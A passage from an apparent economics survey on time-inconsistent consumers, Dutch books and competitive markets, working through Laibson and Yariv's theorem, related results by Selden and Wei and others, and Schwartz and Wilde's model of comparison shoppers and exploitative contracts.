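Laibson treats this as a game between the naive consumer and a sequence of arbitrageurs, and the offers above are its only equilibrium. The first arbitrageur does not care what the second one earns, so a single arbitrageur who planned both days together could take much more. Suppose he offers her (3, 0.5, 4) on day 1. The score is 3 × √(0.5 × 4), the same as before, so a crumb again persuades her. On day 2 she has too little food for that day and far more than she wants for day 3, so she will accept (1.26, 0.63) for what she has left. She finishes with (3, 1.26, 0.63), and he has 1.11 of her six units. He never has to deliver the four units he promised for day 3, because he buys most of them back on day 2. With large enough promises he could take nearly everything she owns, if she believed that he could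 keep them. The loss of 5.6 per cent therefore understates what a monopolist could take from her.

### Why a sophisticated consumer escapes

Now suppose the consumer has the same preferences but predicts her own behaviour correctly. She knows that on day 2 she will accept a bundle with twice as much food for day 2 as for day 3, because that split lets the second arbitrageur satisfy her with the least food. When the first arbitrageur proposes (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), she foresees that she will eat (2.91, 1.84, 0.92). This scores only 3.78 on day 1, so she refuses. She still has two units for day 2 and one for day 3, which is already the split she will want on day 2, so the second arbitrageur can't profit from her either.

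If the first arbitrageur looks for a better offer, he may as well choose a bundle of the form (c₁, 2c, c), since she will end up with a two-to-one split anyway. This bundle contains c₁ + 3c units and scores c₁ × √2 × c, so she accepts only if c₁ × c is at least 3. The product of c₁ and 3c must then be at least 9, and their sum is smallest when both equal 3. That gives c₁ = 3 and c = 1, which is the bundle she already owns. He therefore can't profit from her, although she is as inconsistent as the naive consumer and on day 1 would still like her future self to divide the last three units equally.

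### The same consumer with competing traders

Suppose instead that several arbitrageurs compete for the naive consumer's business. They cut their margins to zero, as the rival bookmakers did with the rain tickets, so she gets six units of food in exchange for her six and can swap food between any two days one for one.

On day 1 she decides that the best way to divide six units is (3, 1.5, 1.5), which scores 4.5, compared with 4.24 for her endowment. On day 2 she has three units left and wants twice as much today as tomorrow, so she swaps half a unit back and has (2, 1) for the last two days.

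| | One monopolist a day | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Total food eaten | 5.67 | 6 |

She makes the same kind of mistake in both columns. She buys food for day 3 because she expects to want it, then sells some of it the next day. With competing traders, the reversal costs her nothing because she sells at the price she paid.

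She returns exactly to her endowment only by a coincidence of the numbers. If her utility on each day were the square root of her consumption instead of its logarithm, she would plan to eat (4, 1, 1) and would actually eat (4, 1.6, 0.4). Her day-3 self may well be unhappy about this, but the total is still six units, so the extra she eats on day 1, compared with her endowment of (3, 2, 1), offsets what she gives up on days 2 and 3.

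### The theorem and its proof

Laibson and Yariv show that this protection doesn't depend on the particular utility function or on the particular mistake. In their theorem a Dutch book is a trading sequence that strictly reduces a consumer's endowment, and they prove that no consumer takes part in one in a competitive equilibrium. Selden and Wei give the conditions in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*:

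- Consumers take prices as given.
- They know future prices correctly, and the price of food for a given day is the same whenever they trade it.
- On each date, the consumer's preferences are time-separable, and each day's term in her utility rises with consumption but by less and less.

The theorem holds whatever consumers believe about their own later behaviour. It covers naive consumers, sophisticated ones, and those who predict only half of their later impatience or expect to become more patient than they will. It also holds however the weights change between dates. They can follow quasi-hyperbolic discounting, but a consumer could also care most about Tuesday when asked on Sunday and most about Wednesday when asked on Monday.

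The main idea of the proof is short. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the consumer's endowment, c₁, c₂ and c₃ what she finally eats, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the prices. In a competitive market every trade exchanges things of equal value, so no trade changes the value of what she has. If she also wastes nothing, then after any number of trades

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃.

All the prices are positive, so if she ate less than her endowment every day, the left-hand side would be smaller than the right. That can't happen, however many times she changes her mind. The monopolist's trades fail this test because they reduce the value of her bundle, counted one for one, from 6 units to 5.83 and then to 5.67.

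The last step is to show that she wastes nothing. A naive consumer picks the plan she likes best among those she can afford on each date, and Selden and Wei note that she therefore always spends her whole budget. A sophisticated consumer might distrust her future self and want to leave her less to spend. With time-separable preferences, she can do this without throwing anything away, by eating the surplus today. She enjoys it, her later self inherits no more than if she had thrown it away, and eating it doesn't change what her later self wants. If what she ate today could change her later tastes, eating the surplus might backfire, and she might prefer to destroy it. Laibson and Yariv construct an example with non-separable preferences in which a Dutch book does occur in a competitive market.

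Time-separability is sufficient for the result but not necessary. Selden and Wei describe two other families of preferences for which a competitive equilibrium without Dutch books exists. In one of their examples, the consumer's first-day utility is (c₁c₂)^¼ + √(c₁c₃), so the value of food on later days depends on how much she eats on the first. A sophisticated consumer with these preferences still spends exactly what her endowment is worth.

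The equal-value argument would apply even to the academic with cyclic preferences. Suppose contracts A, B and C had market prices a, b and c, and he paid the difference in price at each swap. Going from A to C costs him c − a, from C to B costs b − c, and from B back to A costs a − b. These add up to zero, so he could repeat the cycle indefinitely without losing money. But he might never settle on a contract, and a market in which somebody always wants to trade again has no equilibrium.

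Gabrieli and Ghosal show that a simple three-period economy with a time-inconsistent consumer may have no competitive equilibrium, and Selden and Wei read one of their examples as a warning about preferences that are not time-separable. Laibson and Yariv's theorem does not rule out Dutch books in an economy without an equilibrium, because it applies only at equilibrium prices and does not cover trading while those prices are still being found.

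### Why prices must stay the same

If the price of day-3 food changes overnight, the values before and after no longer match, and the proof fails. An inconsistent consumer can then lose food without dealing with a monopolist.

Suppose a naive consumer has the same preferences as before on day 1, but on day 2 she gives the last day a weight of only a quarter. She owns (3, 2, 1), and at one-for-one prices she moves to (3, 1.5, 1.5). Overnight the price of day-3 food unexpectedly halves, so her remaining food is now worth 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 units of day-2 food. She spends four-fifths of this on day 2, which gives her 1.8 units, and the remaining 0.45 buys 0.9 units for day 3. She ends up eating (3, 1.8, 0.9), which is the same amount on day 1 as she originally owned and less on both other days. Nobody set out to exploit her, but whoever sold her the day-3 food gained from the fall in its price.

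A consumer with consistent preferences could regret the same purchase, but she could not finish with less than her endowment on some days and no more on any other. She bought the first bundle because she liked it at least as much as her endowment. Her preferences were the same on day 2, when she could have kept that bundle, so she must like the final bundle at least as much as the first. She must then like it at least as much as her endowment, so it can't simply be a smaller version of that endowment. The price fall therefore harms the inconsistent consumer in a way it could not harm a consistent one. Assuming that prices are known and constant removes this difference.

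This assumption is stronger than it looks when many consumers are naive. If everybody owns (3, 2, 1) and has the preferences in Laibson's example, then at one-for-one prices they all want to exchange half a unit of day-2 food for day-3 food, and nobody wants to take the other side. These prices can still hold if people postpone the exchange. A consumer who expects the same prices tomorrow loses nothing by waiting, and by tomorrow she no longer wants to trade.

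Selden and Wei assume instead that consumers buy everything they plan to eat on day 1, which they would do if trading again cost even a tiny amount. Day-1 prices must then make everybody content with (3, 2, 1). In this example, a unit of day-2 food must cost 0.75 units of day-1 food, and a unit of day-3 food must cost 1.5. A naive consumer would infer from these prices that tomorrow a unit of day-3 food will cost two units of day-2 food. But tomorrow everybody is more impatient than they expected to be, so the market clears at one for one. Selden and Wei observe that, for this reason, the prices a naive consumer expects generally won't hold in equilibrium.

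So the theorem holds even if people are completely wrong about themselves, as long as they are right about prices. This is plausible for one naive consumer among millions, but harder to believe if most of the market shares her error, since prices then depend on the behaviour that most people are mispredicting.

### Transaction costs and the 2004 version

Laibson and Yariv's paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. It was first listed as a UCLA theory workshop paper in May 2004. Princeton's economics department issued a revised version as a working paper in July 2007, and Selden and Wei still cited it as an unpublished working paper in 2015. Readers can easily check the equal-value argument themselves, but the full theorem is harder to check because it must also account for how each consumer's successive selves respond to one another.

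The 2004 version contains a result about transaction costs that no longer appears in the summary of the 2007 version. Laibson and Yariv found that without such costs a Dutch book was "generically impossible", meaning it could arise only in exceptional cases. With transaction costs, Dutch books become plausible, but only if consumers have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.

A variation on Laibson's example shows why. Suppose that prices are one for one but that the consumer must pay a fixed fee of 0.01 units of food on any day she trades. On day 1 the naive consumer pays the fee and divides the remaining 5.99 units, eating 2.995 and keeping about 1.5 for each later day. On day 2 she pays again and divides what is left into 1.99 and 0.995. She ends up eating (2.995, 1.99, 0.995), which is less than her endowment on every day, so this is a Dutch book in a competitive market.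 A sophisticated consumer with the same endowment knows that she will end up with (3, 2, 1) anyway, so she doesn't trade and pays no fee.

The naive consumer loses only 0.02 units, or a third of 1 per cent of her food. But she would have paid up to 0.174 units to make the first trade, because it seemed to be worth that much to her. The monopolist took exactly that amount. Competition among traders protects her from their margins, but she still bears the real cost of trading, so if the fees were 0.174 on day 1 and 0.160 on day 2, she would eat the same amount as under the monopolist even though every trader offered her a fair price.

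The type of cost matters too. Suppose she instead loses 2 per cent of whatever she exchanges. She then buys slightly less day-3 food on day 1, does not quite sell it all back on day 2, and finishes with about (3, 1.97, 1.01). She has wasted 0.02 units, but she has slightly more day-3 food than in her endowment, so this is not a Dutch book by the strict definition.

Laibson and Yariv concluded in 2004 that markets can filter out time-inconsistent preferences only if people are sufficiently wrong about how they will behave. Trading costs would therefore not remove consumers who know their preferences are inconsistent.

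### What an observer could detect

The theorem rules out Dutch books in competitive markets, but the consumer remains as inconsistent as before. In the competitive version of Laibson's example, she still changes her plan on day 2, and if she was naive on day 1, her forecast was still wrong. It would be hard to detect either from what she ate alone.

Selden and Wei show how complete the disguise can be. With logarithmic utility, naive and sophisticated consumers eat the same amounts at any given prices, and a third consumer whose preferences never change would eat those amounts too. In Laibson's example, this third consumer maximises

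ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃

on day 1 and keeps the same relative weights on day 2. With six units and one-for-one prices she divides them in proportion to 1, ⅔ and ⅓, which gives (3, 2, 1). Selden and Wei call such behaviour "effectively consistent". It isn't a general feature of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With the square-root utility mentioned above, the naive consumer eats (4, 1.6, 0.4), whereas a sophisticated one would eat about (4.14, 1.49, 0.37), because she knows that her later self will divide the remainder badly and so leaves her less of it.

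The two versions of Laibson and Yariv's paper differ in emphasis on this point. The 2004 version reports that time-inconsistent preferences are generically impossible to identify, because under mild conditions a standard model with consistent preferences can explain any set of demands. It adds that this model will predict poorly when consumers move from one market to another. For example, an economist who had watched the naive consumer in a competitive market might attribute to her the consistent preferences above. He would then predict that she would refuse the monopolist's first offer of (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), because it is clearly worse than (3, 2, 1) by those preferences, but she would accept it.

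Laibson and Yariv wrote in 2007 that non-standard preferences lead to "qualitatively different equilibrium outcomes", and they described a way to test the standard model. Their test extends the strong axiom of revealed preference to choices over time. Under the ordinary axiom, if someone buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, no chain of her other choices should show that she prefers the second. An economist can therefore look for contradictions in her purchases without knowing her utility function.

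These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a test of this kind requires several sets of choices by the same person at different prices. Selden and Wei, following Felix Kubler, point out that a consumer's lifetime spending is in effect a single observation, which is seldom enough to contradict a theory. They suggest collecting more observations through laboratory experiments. Another option is to record what people buy in advance as well as what they finally consume. In Laibson's example, the naive consumer would buy claims to 1.5 units of food for each of the last two days and then exchange some of them on day 2, while the consistent consumer would hold claims to two units and one unit from the start.

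## What the theorem does not protect against

Laibson and Yariv's theorem assumes that a consumer's preferences are time-separable and that she knows future prices, and either assumption can fail. Even if both hold, the theorem rules out only that she ends up with less than she started with. She can still trade at fair prices and finish with a bundle that, on each of the three days, she likes less than the one she gave up.

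### Throwing food away

The proof relies on a sophisticated consumer eating any surplus that she wants to keep from her later self. This can fail if today's meal changes what she wants tomorrow, as it does in Laibson and Yariv's counterexample, which Selden and Wei restate for three days in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*. On day 1 the consumer cares only about food for day 3, but on day 2 she also wants to eat at once:

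- On day 1 she maximises U₁ = c₃.
- On day 2 she maximises U₂ = ln(c₁ + a·c₂ + c₃) + c₂, where a is between 0 and 1.

The second function is not separable, because all three days' food appears inside the same logarithm. The more she ate on day 1, the less she values an extra bite on day 3.

Let a be ½ and let food for any two days trade one for one. If she moves a little food from day 3 to day 2, the last term of U₂ rises by that amount, but the sum inside the logarithm falls by half of it. The move is worth making as long as that sum is above ½. She therefore keeps moving food until the sum falls to ½ or none is left for day 3. The richer she is on day 2, the less she leaves for day 3.

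Suppose that her endowment is worth 0.8 units and that she predicts all this correctly. On day 1 she could do any of the following:

| Choice on day 1 | Left for days 2 and 3 | Food eaten (c₁, c₂, c₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 0.8 | (0, 0.6, 0.2) |
| Eat 0.3 | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.5, 0) |
| Throw away 0.3 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.5) |

Eating the surplus is the worst choice, because eating more on day 1 makes her even less willing to save on day 2. Her best choice is to throw away 0.3 units, which raises c₃ from 0.2 to 0.5. If her endowment was (0.1, 0.1, 0.6), she consumes less than her endowment on every day. This calculation takes the prices as given for one consumer, but Selden and Wei report that Laibson and Yariv's example also works at equilibrium prices, for suitable endowments and values of a.

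Nobody gains from this Dutch book, because the food is destroyed. It also harms a sophisticated consumer, whereas the monopolist exploited a naive one. A naive consumer with these preferences would save all 0.8 units, believing she would eat them on day 3, and would finish with (0, 0.6, 0.2), which is still worth 0.8. Only the sophisticated consumer destroys food, because that is her best way to feed herself on day 3.

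The utility functions are contrived, but separability is a strong assumption about real people. Someone trying to quit smoking may throw away half a packet because finishing it would strengthen the craving. Selden and Wei mention a "widely held aversion" among economists to assuming that utility is additively separable over time.

Their alternative condition is effective consistency, under which naive and sophisticated consumers eat the same at any prices as somebody whose preferences never change. Selden and Wei prove that two families of preferences have this property:

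- U₁ = f₁(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃) and U₂ = f₂(g(c₁)c₂, g(c₁)c₃). The function g is the same on both days, but f₁ and f₂ may differ.
- U₁ = f(c₁) + g₁(c₂) + c₃ and U₂ = g₂(c₂) + c₃. The consumer changes her mind only about the value of food on day 2.

In the first family, her day-1 spending does not depend on f₁, f₂ or later prices, so her two selves disagree only about how to divide the rest. One example is a consumer with U₁ = (c₁c₂)^¼ + √(c₁c₃) whose day-2 self values the last two days equally. With six units and one-for-one prices, a naive consumer plans to eat about (3, 0.5, 2.5) but eats (3, 1.5, 1.5). A sophisticated consumer knows that her later self will split the remainder equally, so both terms of U₁ depend only on the product of c₁ and what she leaves. That product is largest when each is three, and throwing food away would reduce it, so she wastes nothing.

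Effective consistency protects a consumer only at market prices. The naive consumer with logarithmic utility is effectively consistent, yet the monopolist took 5.6 per cent of her food. Selden and Wei make the same point about carefully chosen trades outside a market. They leave open whether consumers with other preferences are effectively consistent.

### Prices that consumers help to move

The second assumption, that everybody forecasts prices correctly, requires that market-clearing prices exist. Gabrieli and Ghosal (2009), in *Non-Existence of Competitive Equilibria with Dynamically Inconsistent Preferences*, show that they may not. In their economy, identical consumers each own a tree that bears one unit of fruit a day. The fruit cannot be stored, so people can save only by buying all or part of another tree. In equilibrium, the price of trees must make everybody content to hold exactly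 one.

Their first example has a sophisticated consumer whose day-2 preferences are not separable. On day 2 the market can clear only if a tree costs 0.2 units of fruit. At that price, a consumer who starts the day with half a tree ends it with about 1.08 trees, while one who starts with two trees ends it with about 0.79. As in Laibson and Yariv's counterexample, greater wealth on day 2 leads to less food on day 3. If her day-1 self cares enough about day 3 (with these numbers, more than five times as much as about day 2), she wants less than a whole tree even if trees are free. If the price were negative, she would want an unlimited number of trees because people would pay her to take them. No price on day 1 therefore clears the market, and this remains true if the numbers change slightly.

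Separable preferences avoid this problem. Luttmer and Mariotti (2005) show in *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent* that an equilibrium exists when preferences are additively separable and consumers play a sophisticated game against their later selves.

Separability does not help if everybody is naive. Gabrieli and Ghosal prove that an economy of identical naive consumers never has an equilibrium in which they forecast prices correctly. With the preferences in Laibson's example, they are content with one tree each on day 1 only if they expect a tree to sell for one unit of fruit on day 2. By then they are more impatient than they expected, so at that price each would try to sell a third of her tree. With only sellers in the market, the price falls to half a unit.

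Gabrieli and Ghosal call such an outcome a temporary equilibrium, because the market clears each day even though people's first-day forecasts were wrong. Nobody loses any fruit, since everybody is alike and eats what her own tree bears. The wrong forecast would lead to a loss only if somebody took the other side of a trade based on it.

Suppose one trader foresees the fall in the price of day-3 fruit. On day 1 he sells a naive consumer a claim to 0.03 units of day-3 fruit for 0.03 units of day-2 fruit, adding a tiny amount to persuade her. On day 2, day-3 fruit is worth half as much as she expected, and she also wants to eat more immediately, so she sells about 0.04 units of it for 0.02 units to eat that day. She ends up with 1 unit on day 1 and about 0.99 on each of days 2 and 3, when her tree would have given her 1 unit every day. The trader can do this without any power to set prices,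 as long as he forecasts them better than she does.

However, if there were many such traders, they would compete to sell day-3 fruit on day 1 and buy it back more cheaply on day 2, which would push the two prices together. Once the prices matched, the naive consumer could read the correct forecast from the day-1 price without understanding herself any better. The theorem's assumption about prices could then hold even if most consumers were naive. But this depends on other people understanding these consumers and having enough fruit or credit to trade on that knowledge. A few traders with little credit would leave a gap between the prices and go on profiting from it.

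### Worse off on every day

Now suppose that preferences are separable and prices are known and constant. Laibson gives an example in which the consumer still comes to regret the market. She has the same logarithmic preferences as before, but she starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5). At one-for-one prices this is worth six units, so she again ends up eating (3, 2, 1). Each of her three selves prefers the original endowment:

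| Self | Utility function | Utility of (2.5, 2, 1.5) | Utility of (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) | 1.466 | 1.445 |
| Day 2 | ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| Day 3 | ln c₃ | 0.405 | 0 |

On day 1 the loss is small, equivalent to about 2 per cent of that day's food. By day 3 she has lost a third of her dinner. But no Dutch book has occurred, because her food is still worth six units and she ate more on day 1 than she originally owned.

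Economists often hesitate to say that a time-inconsistent person is worse off, because her selves disagree and somebody has to decide whose opinion counts. Here all three selves agree that she is worse off. Even if the first self knows exactly what will happen, she can't prevent it by staying out of the market. If she makes no trade on day 1, she has 3.5 units for the last two days, and on day 2 she will divide them into 2.33 and 1.17. Her day-1 utility is then 1.417, lower than the 1.445 she gets by trading, so if she will be able to trade on day 2, she does better to trade on day 1 too. She would be happiest if the market closed on both days, or if she alone could bind herself.

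A naive consumer ends up with the same outcome, but she expects to eat (3, 1.5, 1.5). That plan has a day-1 utility of 1.504, so on day 1 she believes that the market has made her better off.

The example takes one-for-one prices as given, but somebody must lend her the extra half unit on day 1. Suppose all consumers are sophisticated and have the same preferences, but half own (2.5, 2, 1.5) and the other half own (3.5, 2, 0.5). At one-for-one prices, each wants to eat (3, 2, 1). Together, one consumer from each group owns (6, 4, 2), which is exactly what the two want to eat, so every market clears. The second group gains from the trades on all three days, while the first group loses on all three.

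This equilibrium even counts as efficient by the usual standard. An allocation is efficient on day 1 if no other division of the same food would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, judged by their day-1 preferences. Luttmer and Mariotti show that equilibria are efficient in this sense if everybody has the same discount factors and the same utility function, from a standard family that includes the logarithm. But this efficiency doesn't guarantee that each person gains from trading. A consistent consumer who knows the prices has that guarantee because she could always have kept her endowment, but an inconsistent consumer can't rely on her later self to keep it.

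Luttmer and Mariotti point out that the efficiency result is something of a coincidence. Normally a market equilibrium is efficient because a consumer would already have bought any bundle she preferred and could afford. A time-inconsistent consumer may prefer a bundle that she can afford but cannot obtain, because her later self would trade it away. This distorts her choice on day 1 by an amount that depends on the share of her remaining wealth she will spend on day 2. Here everybody will spend two-thirds of it, so the distortion is the same for everyone and no mutually beneficial exchange remains.

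If consistent consumers with the weights 1, ⅔ and ⅓ replace the second group, they too choose (3, 2, 1). Prices and consumption don't change, but the equilibrium is no longer efficient. An inconsistent consumer could give a consistent one 0.15 units of day-2 food in return for 0.1 units of day-3 food. They would then have (3, 1.85, 1.1) and (3, 2.15, 0.9), which both would prefer on day 1. If they made this exchange then, the inconsistent consumer would want to reverse it on day 2. Luttmer and Mariotti prove that equilibria are inefficient for almost all endowments if utility functions lie outside the special family over every range of consumption.

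In principle, a market in commitments could repair the damage. The first self would buy an unbreakable contract for (3, 1.5, 1.5) if she could. Laibson lists four requirements for this to work. The consumer must be sophisticated enough to want the contract. The contract must allow for illness, lost jobs and everything else the three-day model leaves out. No third party may help her out of it. And the risk that her plan is mistaken must be small, because she can't undo the contract. Competition makes the third requirement hard to meet, because on day 2 she would pay a rival firm to release her.

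### Telling consistent and inconsistent consumers apart

The naive consumer with logarithmic utility and the consistent one with weights 1, ⅔ and ⅓ both eat (3, 2, 1), and they would eat the same amounts as each other at any prices. The naive consumer always spends half her wealth on day 1 and two-thirds of what is left on day 2. Her spending over the three days is therefore a half, a third and a sixth of her wealth, in proportion to the consistent consumer's weights. If day-3 food cost twice as much, for example, both would eat (3, 2, 0.5).

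A consumer who keeps changing her mind can also look consistent over longer periods. Selden and Wei derive the weights that would lead a consistent consumer to make the same choices over any number of days. If every later day counts half as much as the present, the weights for four days are 1, ¾, ½ and ¼, and they fall by equal steps however many days there are. The consumer who always favours today therefore looks like somebody whose interest in food fades steadily as the end approaches. The textbook consumer instead marks down each successive day by a constant proportion. An economist who tested the textbook model with logarithmic utility would reject it, but the data would not justify concluding that the consumer he observed changes her mind.

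Neither consumer ever falls victim to a Dutch book in a competitive market, so the absence of Dutch books there is no evidence of coherent preferences. Laibson and Yariv's test, the dynamic version of the strong axiom of revealed preference, instead checks whether a consumer's choices at different prices contradict each other.

A simple case shows how time inconsistency can lead to such a contradiction. A naive consumer has six units of wealth, and food for the first two days always costs 1. On day 1 she intends to save for day 3, so she maximises √c₁ + √c₃. On day 2 she gives day 3 so little weight that she eats everything she has left.

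- If day-3 food also costs 1, she eats three units on day 1 and saves three. She then eats those on day 2, so she consumes (3, 3, 0).
- If day-3 food costs ½, saving looks more attractive. She eats two units on day 1 and saves the other four, but again eats them on day 2, so she consumes (2, 4, 0).

Both bundles cost six in both situations, so she could have had either one each time. Her first choice reveals a preference for (3, 3, 0) and her second a preference for (2, 4, 0), which violates the axiom. The price of a food she never ate changed what she ate, because on day 1 she believed she would eat that food. Unlike the search for Dutch books, this test can detect an inconsistent consumer in a market that treats her fairly.

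The test cannot detect the consumer with logarithmic utility, however many prices the economist tries. Selden and Wei warn that when a consumer's choices satisfy the axiom, the economist can construct a utility function that fits them but can never tell whether it is the consumer's actual utility function, and that one more observation might contradict that function.

*Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) characterises the data that inconsistent consumers, whether naive or sophisticated, could produce under very general preferences. Inconsistency is hard to identify from purchases because it is a gap between a plan and an action, and purchase data usually record only the action. In 2021 Blow, Browning and Crawford published a test for sophisticated consumers with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, but *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*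 (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2025) shows that a consumer can pass it without having the preferences it was designed to identify.

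## Schwartz's account of how much irrationality the market permits

Laibson and Yariv's theorem is about whether a consumer can suffer a sure loss in a market where everybody knows the prices. Alan Schwartz, a law professor at Yale, asked instead how many bad contracts survive when people have to visit firms to find out what they offer. In the model in *How Much Irrationality Does the Market Permit?* (Schwartz 2008), consumers are either sophisticated or naive, meaning more prone to error. They also differ in whether they look around for the contract they prefer or visit a single firm. Each firm offers either an exploitative contract or an alternative to it.

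Schwartz finds that when consumers shop around, firms do not charge the monopoly price for either contract and sometimes charge the competitive price. He also finds that exploitative contracts become rarer, and may vanish, when enough consumers are sophisticated and naive consumers are willing to pay relatively little for the contract they prefer. Both results rely on some consumers protecting others, an idea Schwartz worked out in the 1970s with the economist Louis Wilde.

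### Shoppers who protect other people

Supporters of the Truth in Lending Act, which made American lenders quote interest rates in a standard form, disagreed about how many careful borrowers a market needs. Senator Paul Douglas thought 10 per cent could "police" it. A national commission wanted between a third and a half of borrowers to know the interest rates, and some of them to shop around for credit. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, observed that neither Douglas nor the commission had given a reason for these figures, and proposed a way to calculate the share needed.

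A shop with many customers can't easily tell who has compared prices, so it offers everybody the same deal. If it raises its price, the customers who compare go elsewhere, and the shop may lose more from them than it gains from those who stay. This is often called the informed-minority argument. Van Loo's *Helping Buyers Beware* gives the example of a store that raises the prices of items most customers hardly notice. If enough sophisticated customers changed stores in response, the extra money from the others might not make up for the lost sales.

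Many earlier models gave a more pessimistic result. Suppose every shop charges $400 for a clothes dryer and it costs $5 to visit another shop. One shop can raise its price to $404 without losing customers, because nobody will spend $5 to save $4. The other shops can do the same, so $400 is not an equilibrium, and neither is any other price below the most that consumers will pay.

Schwartz and Wilde avoid this conclusion by assuming that some people visit a preset number of shops whatever they find in the first one. Such people may enjoy shopping, distrust their own guesses about prices, or want to make the most of a trip into town. The theory fails without this assumption, but the assumption is fairly mild, because in every market that researchers had studied, a considerable share of buyers visited more than one shop.

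The number of comparers a market needs then depends on what a firm could gain by giving up on them. Suppose all firms charge the competitive price, which just covers their costs, and a share X of consumers compare. A firm that raises its price to L, the most that consumers will pay, keeps a fraction 1 − X of its customers. If it normally sells s units, has fixed costs F (including a return on investment) and pays c for each extra unit, the higher price gains it nothing as long as (1 − X) × s × (L − c) is no more than F. Rearranged, this is the threshold in the article:

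X ≥ 1 − F / (s(L − c)).

In the article's example, a dryer has variable costs of $200, firms charge double that, and consumers would pay at most $500. A shop that raises its price from $400 to $500 makes $300 on each dryer instead of $200, so it gains only if it keeps more than two-thirds of its customers. If at least a third of consumers compare prices, the price stays at $400.

When fewer consumers compare prices, some shops can survive on sales to those who don't. Suppose each consumer who compares visits two shops. If between 20 and 33 per cent of consumers compare, prices in the model cluster at $400, with others spread up to $500. Below 20 per cent, the cluster disappears. If only 10 per cent compare, every price lies between about $445 and $500.

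Surveys at the time found that at least 35 per cent of people buying major appliances visited two or more shops. Schwartz and Wilde concluded that a market with roughly these costs would be competitive, even though nearly two-thirds of its customers knew only the price they had paid. However, such a market has only narrowly enough comparison shoppers, and the required share rises to 60 per cent if consumers would pay up to $700 for a dryer. Schwartz and Wilde concede that these maximum prices are hard to measure, because people may report one figure in a survey and pay another in a shop.

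Their application to real data is looser than the formula. They judged the car loan market competitive partly because interest rates clustered, although in a 1971 survey the usual gap between the highest and lowest rates in a state was about five percentage points. Only 30 per cent of the relevant car buyers had consulted another source of credit, though the researchers thought this figure understated how much people searched.

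### Two contracts and two kinds of consumer

In the 2008 article, Schwartz adds the possibility that people who compare offers may still choose badly. He calls the two contracts "exploitative" and "naive" in the abstract. The "naive contract" is most likely the harmless one, which sophisticated consumers prefer, so "ordinary contract" is a clearer name that won't be mistaken for the contract naive consumers buy. Schwartz finds that exploitative contracts become rarer when naive consumers will pay little for the contract they prefer, which makes sense only if they prefer the exploitative one.

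The dryer market can illustrate both of his results, although the numbers below are not his. Suppose each shop normally has 100 customers. Sixty visit no other shop. The other forty each compare two shops, so each shop receives eighty visits from comparers and sells to forty of them.

Under the ordinary contract, the buyer gets the dryer for $400. The exploitative contract adds a repair guarantee that never pays out and commits the buyer to $150 of inspections by an outside mechanic. The guarantee costs the shop nothing. Sophisticated consumers refuse this contract because the dryer is worth $500 to them and the inspections reduce that to $350. Naive consumers overlook the inspections and would pay extra for the guarantee, so in this example they misjudge what the contract will cost, not their own later tastes.

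If every other shop sells the ordinary contract, a shop that switches can charge $400 plus nearly all of what the guarantee seems worth. It loses its sophisticated customers but sells to every naive visitor, including comparers who might otherwise have bought from the other shop on their list. It must still cover fixed costs of $20,000.

| Share of consumers who are naive | Extra they would pay for the guarantee | Dryers the shop sells | Margin per dryer | Profit after fixed costs |
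|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 | 70 | $240 | −$3,200 |
| 50% | $100 | 70 | $300 | +$1,000 |
| 70% | $40 | 98 | $240 | +$3,520 |
| 70% | $100 | 98 | $300 | +$9,400 |

The exploitative contract fails only in the first row, where there are enough sophisticated consumers and the naive ones don't value the guarantee very much. If half of consumers are naive, switching to it is profitable when the naive value the guarantee at more than about $86. If they value it at $40, switching is profitable once about 60 per cent of consumers are naive.

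In the second row, some of the other shops will copy the profitable contract. As the guarantee spreads, more naive comparers find it at both of the shops they visit and take the cheaper offer. Once one shop in twelve sells the guarantee, the most expensive of these shops, which charges $500, only breaks even. It sells to thirty naive people who visit no other shop and to about thirty-seven whose other shop offered only the ordinary contract. The rest of the shops selling the guarantee charge between about $486 and $500.

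None of them charges the monopoly price of $600. A shop that did would sell only to the thirty naive people who go nowhere else, and it would lose $8,000. A shop that charged the monopoly price of $500 for the ordinary contract would also lose money, because 40 per cent of consumers compare, which is above the threshold of a third. In the working paper of the same title, Schwartz (2007) concludes that comparison shopping therefore reduces how much money passes from consumers to firms. Naive consumers may still get a bad contract.

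Comparison shopping by naive consumers can even help the exploitative contract to survive. In the first row of the table, the switching shop fails because it sells only seventy dryers. If all consumers compared two shops, it would receive a hundred visits from naive consumers, sell each of them a dryer with a guarantee for about $440, and make $4,000. Comparing shops keeps the price down, but it also leads people to the contract they mistakenly prefer. *Deception and Competition in Search Markets* (Gamp and Krähmer, 2018) models a market where firms can deceive naive consumers with inferior products, and shows that superior products disappear altogether as searching becomes easier. So making shopping easier, which the 1979 article recommends for uncompetitive markets, may not help when buyers misjudge what they find.

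A naive consumer who pays $490 for her dryer and $150 for inspections has spent $640 on something worth $500 to her. This is a bad deal, but it is not a Dutch book by Laibson and Yariv's definition, because she now owns a dryer she did not own before. Their theorem holds even if every consumer is naive, but in the dryer market she relies on other customers to refuse the guarantee. If all customers were naive, every shop would sell the guarantee.

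### Unread terms and targeted offers

Comparison shoppers may protect other buyers from high prices but not from bad contract terms. Schwartz and Wilde raise this difficulty themselves with the example of an acceleration clause, which lets a lender demand the whole debt at once if the borrower misses a payment. If every firm puts such a clause in fine print and legal language, comparison shoppers will force the advertised price down to the competitive level, but buyers will still bear a cost that the price does not reflect.

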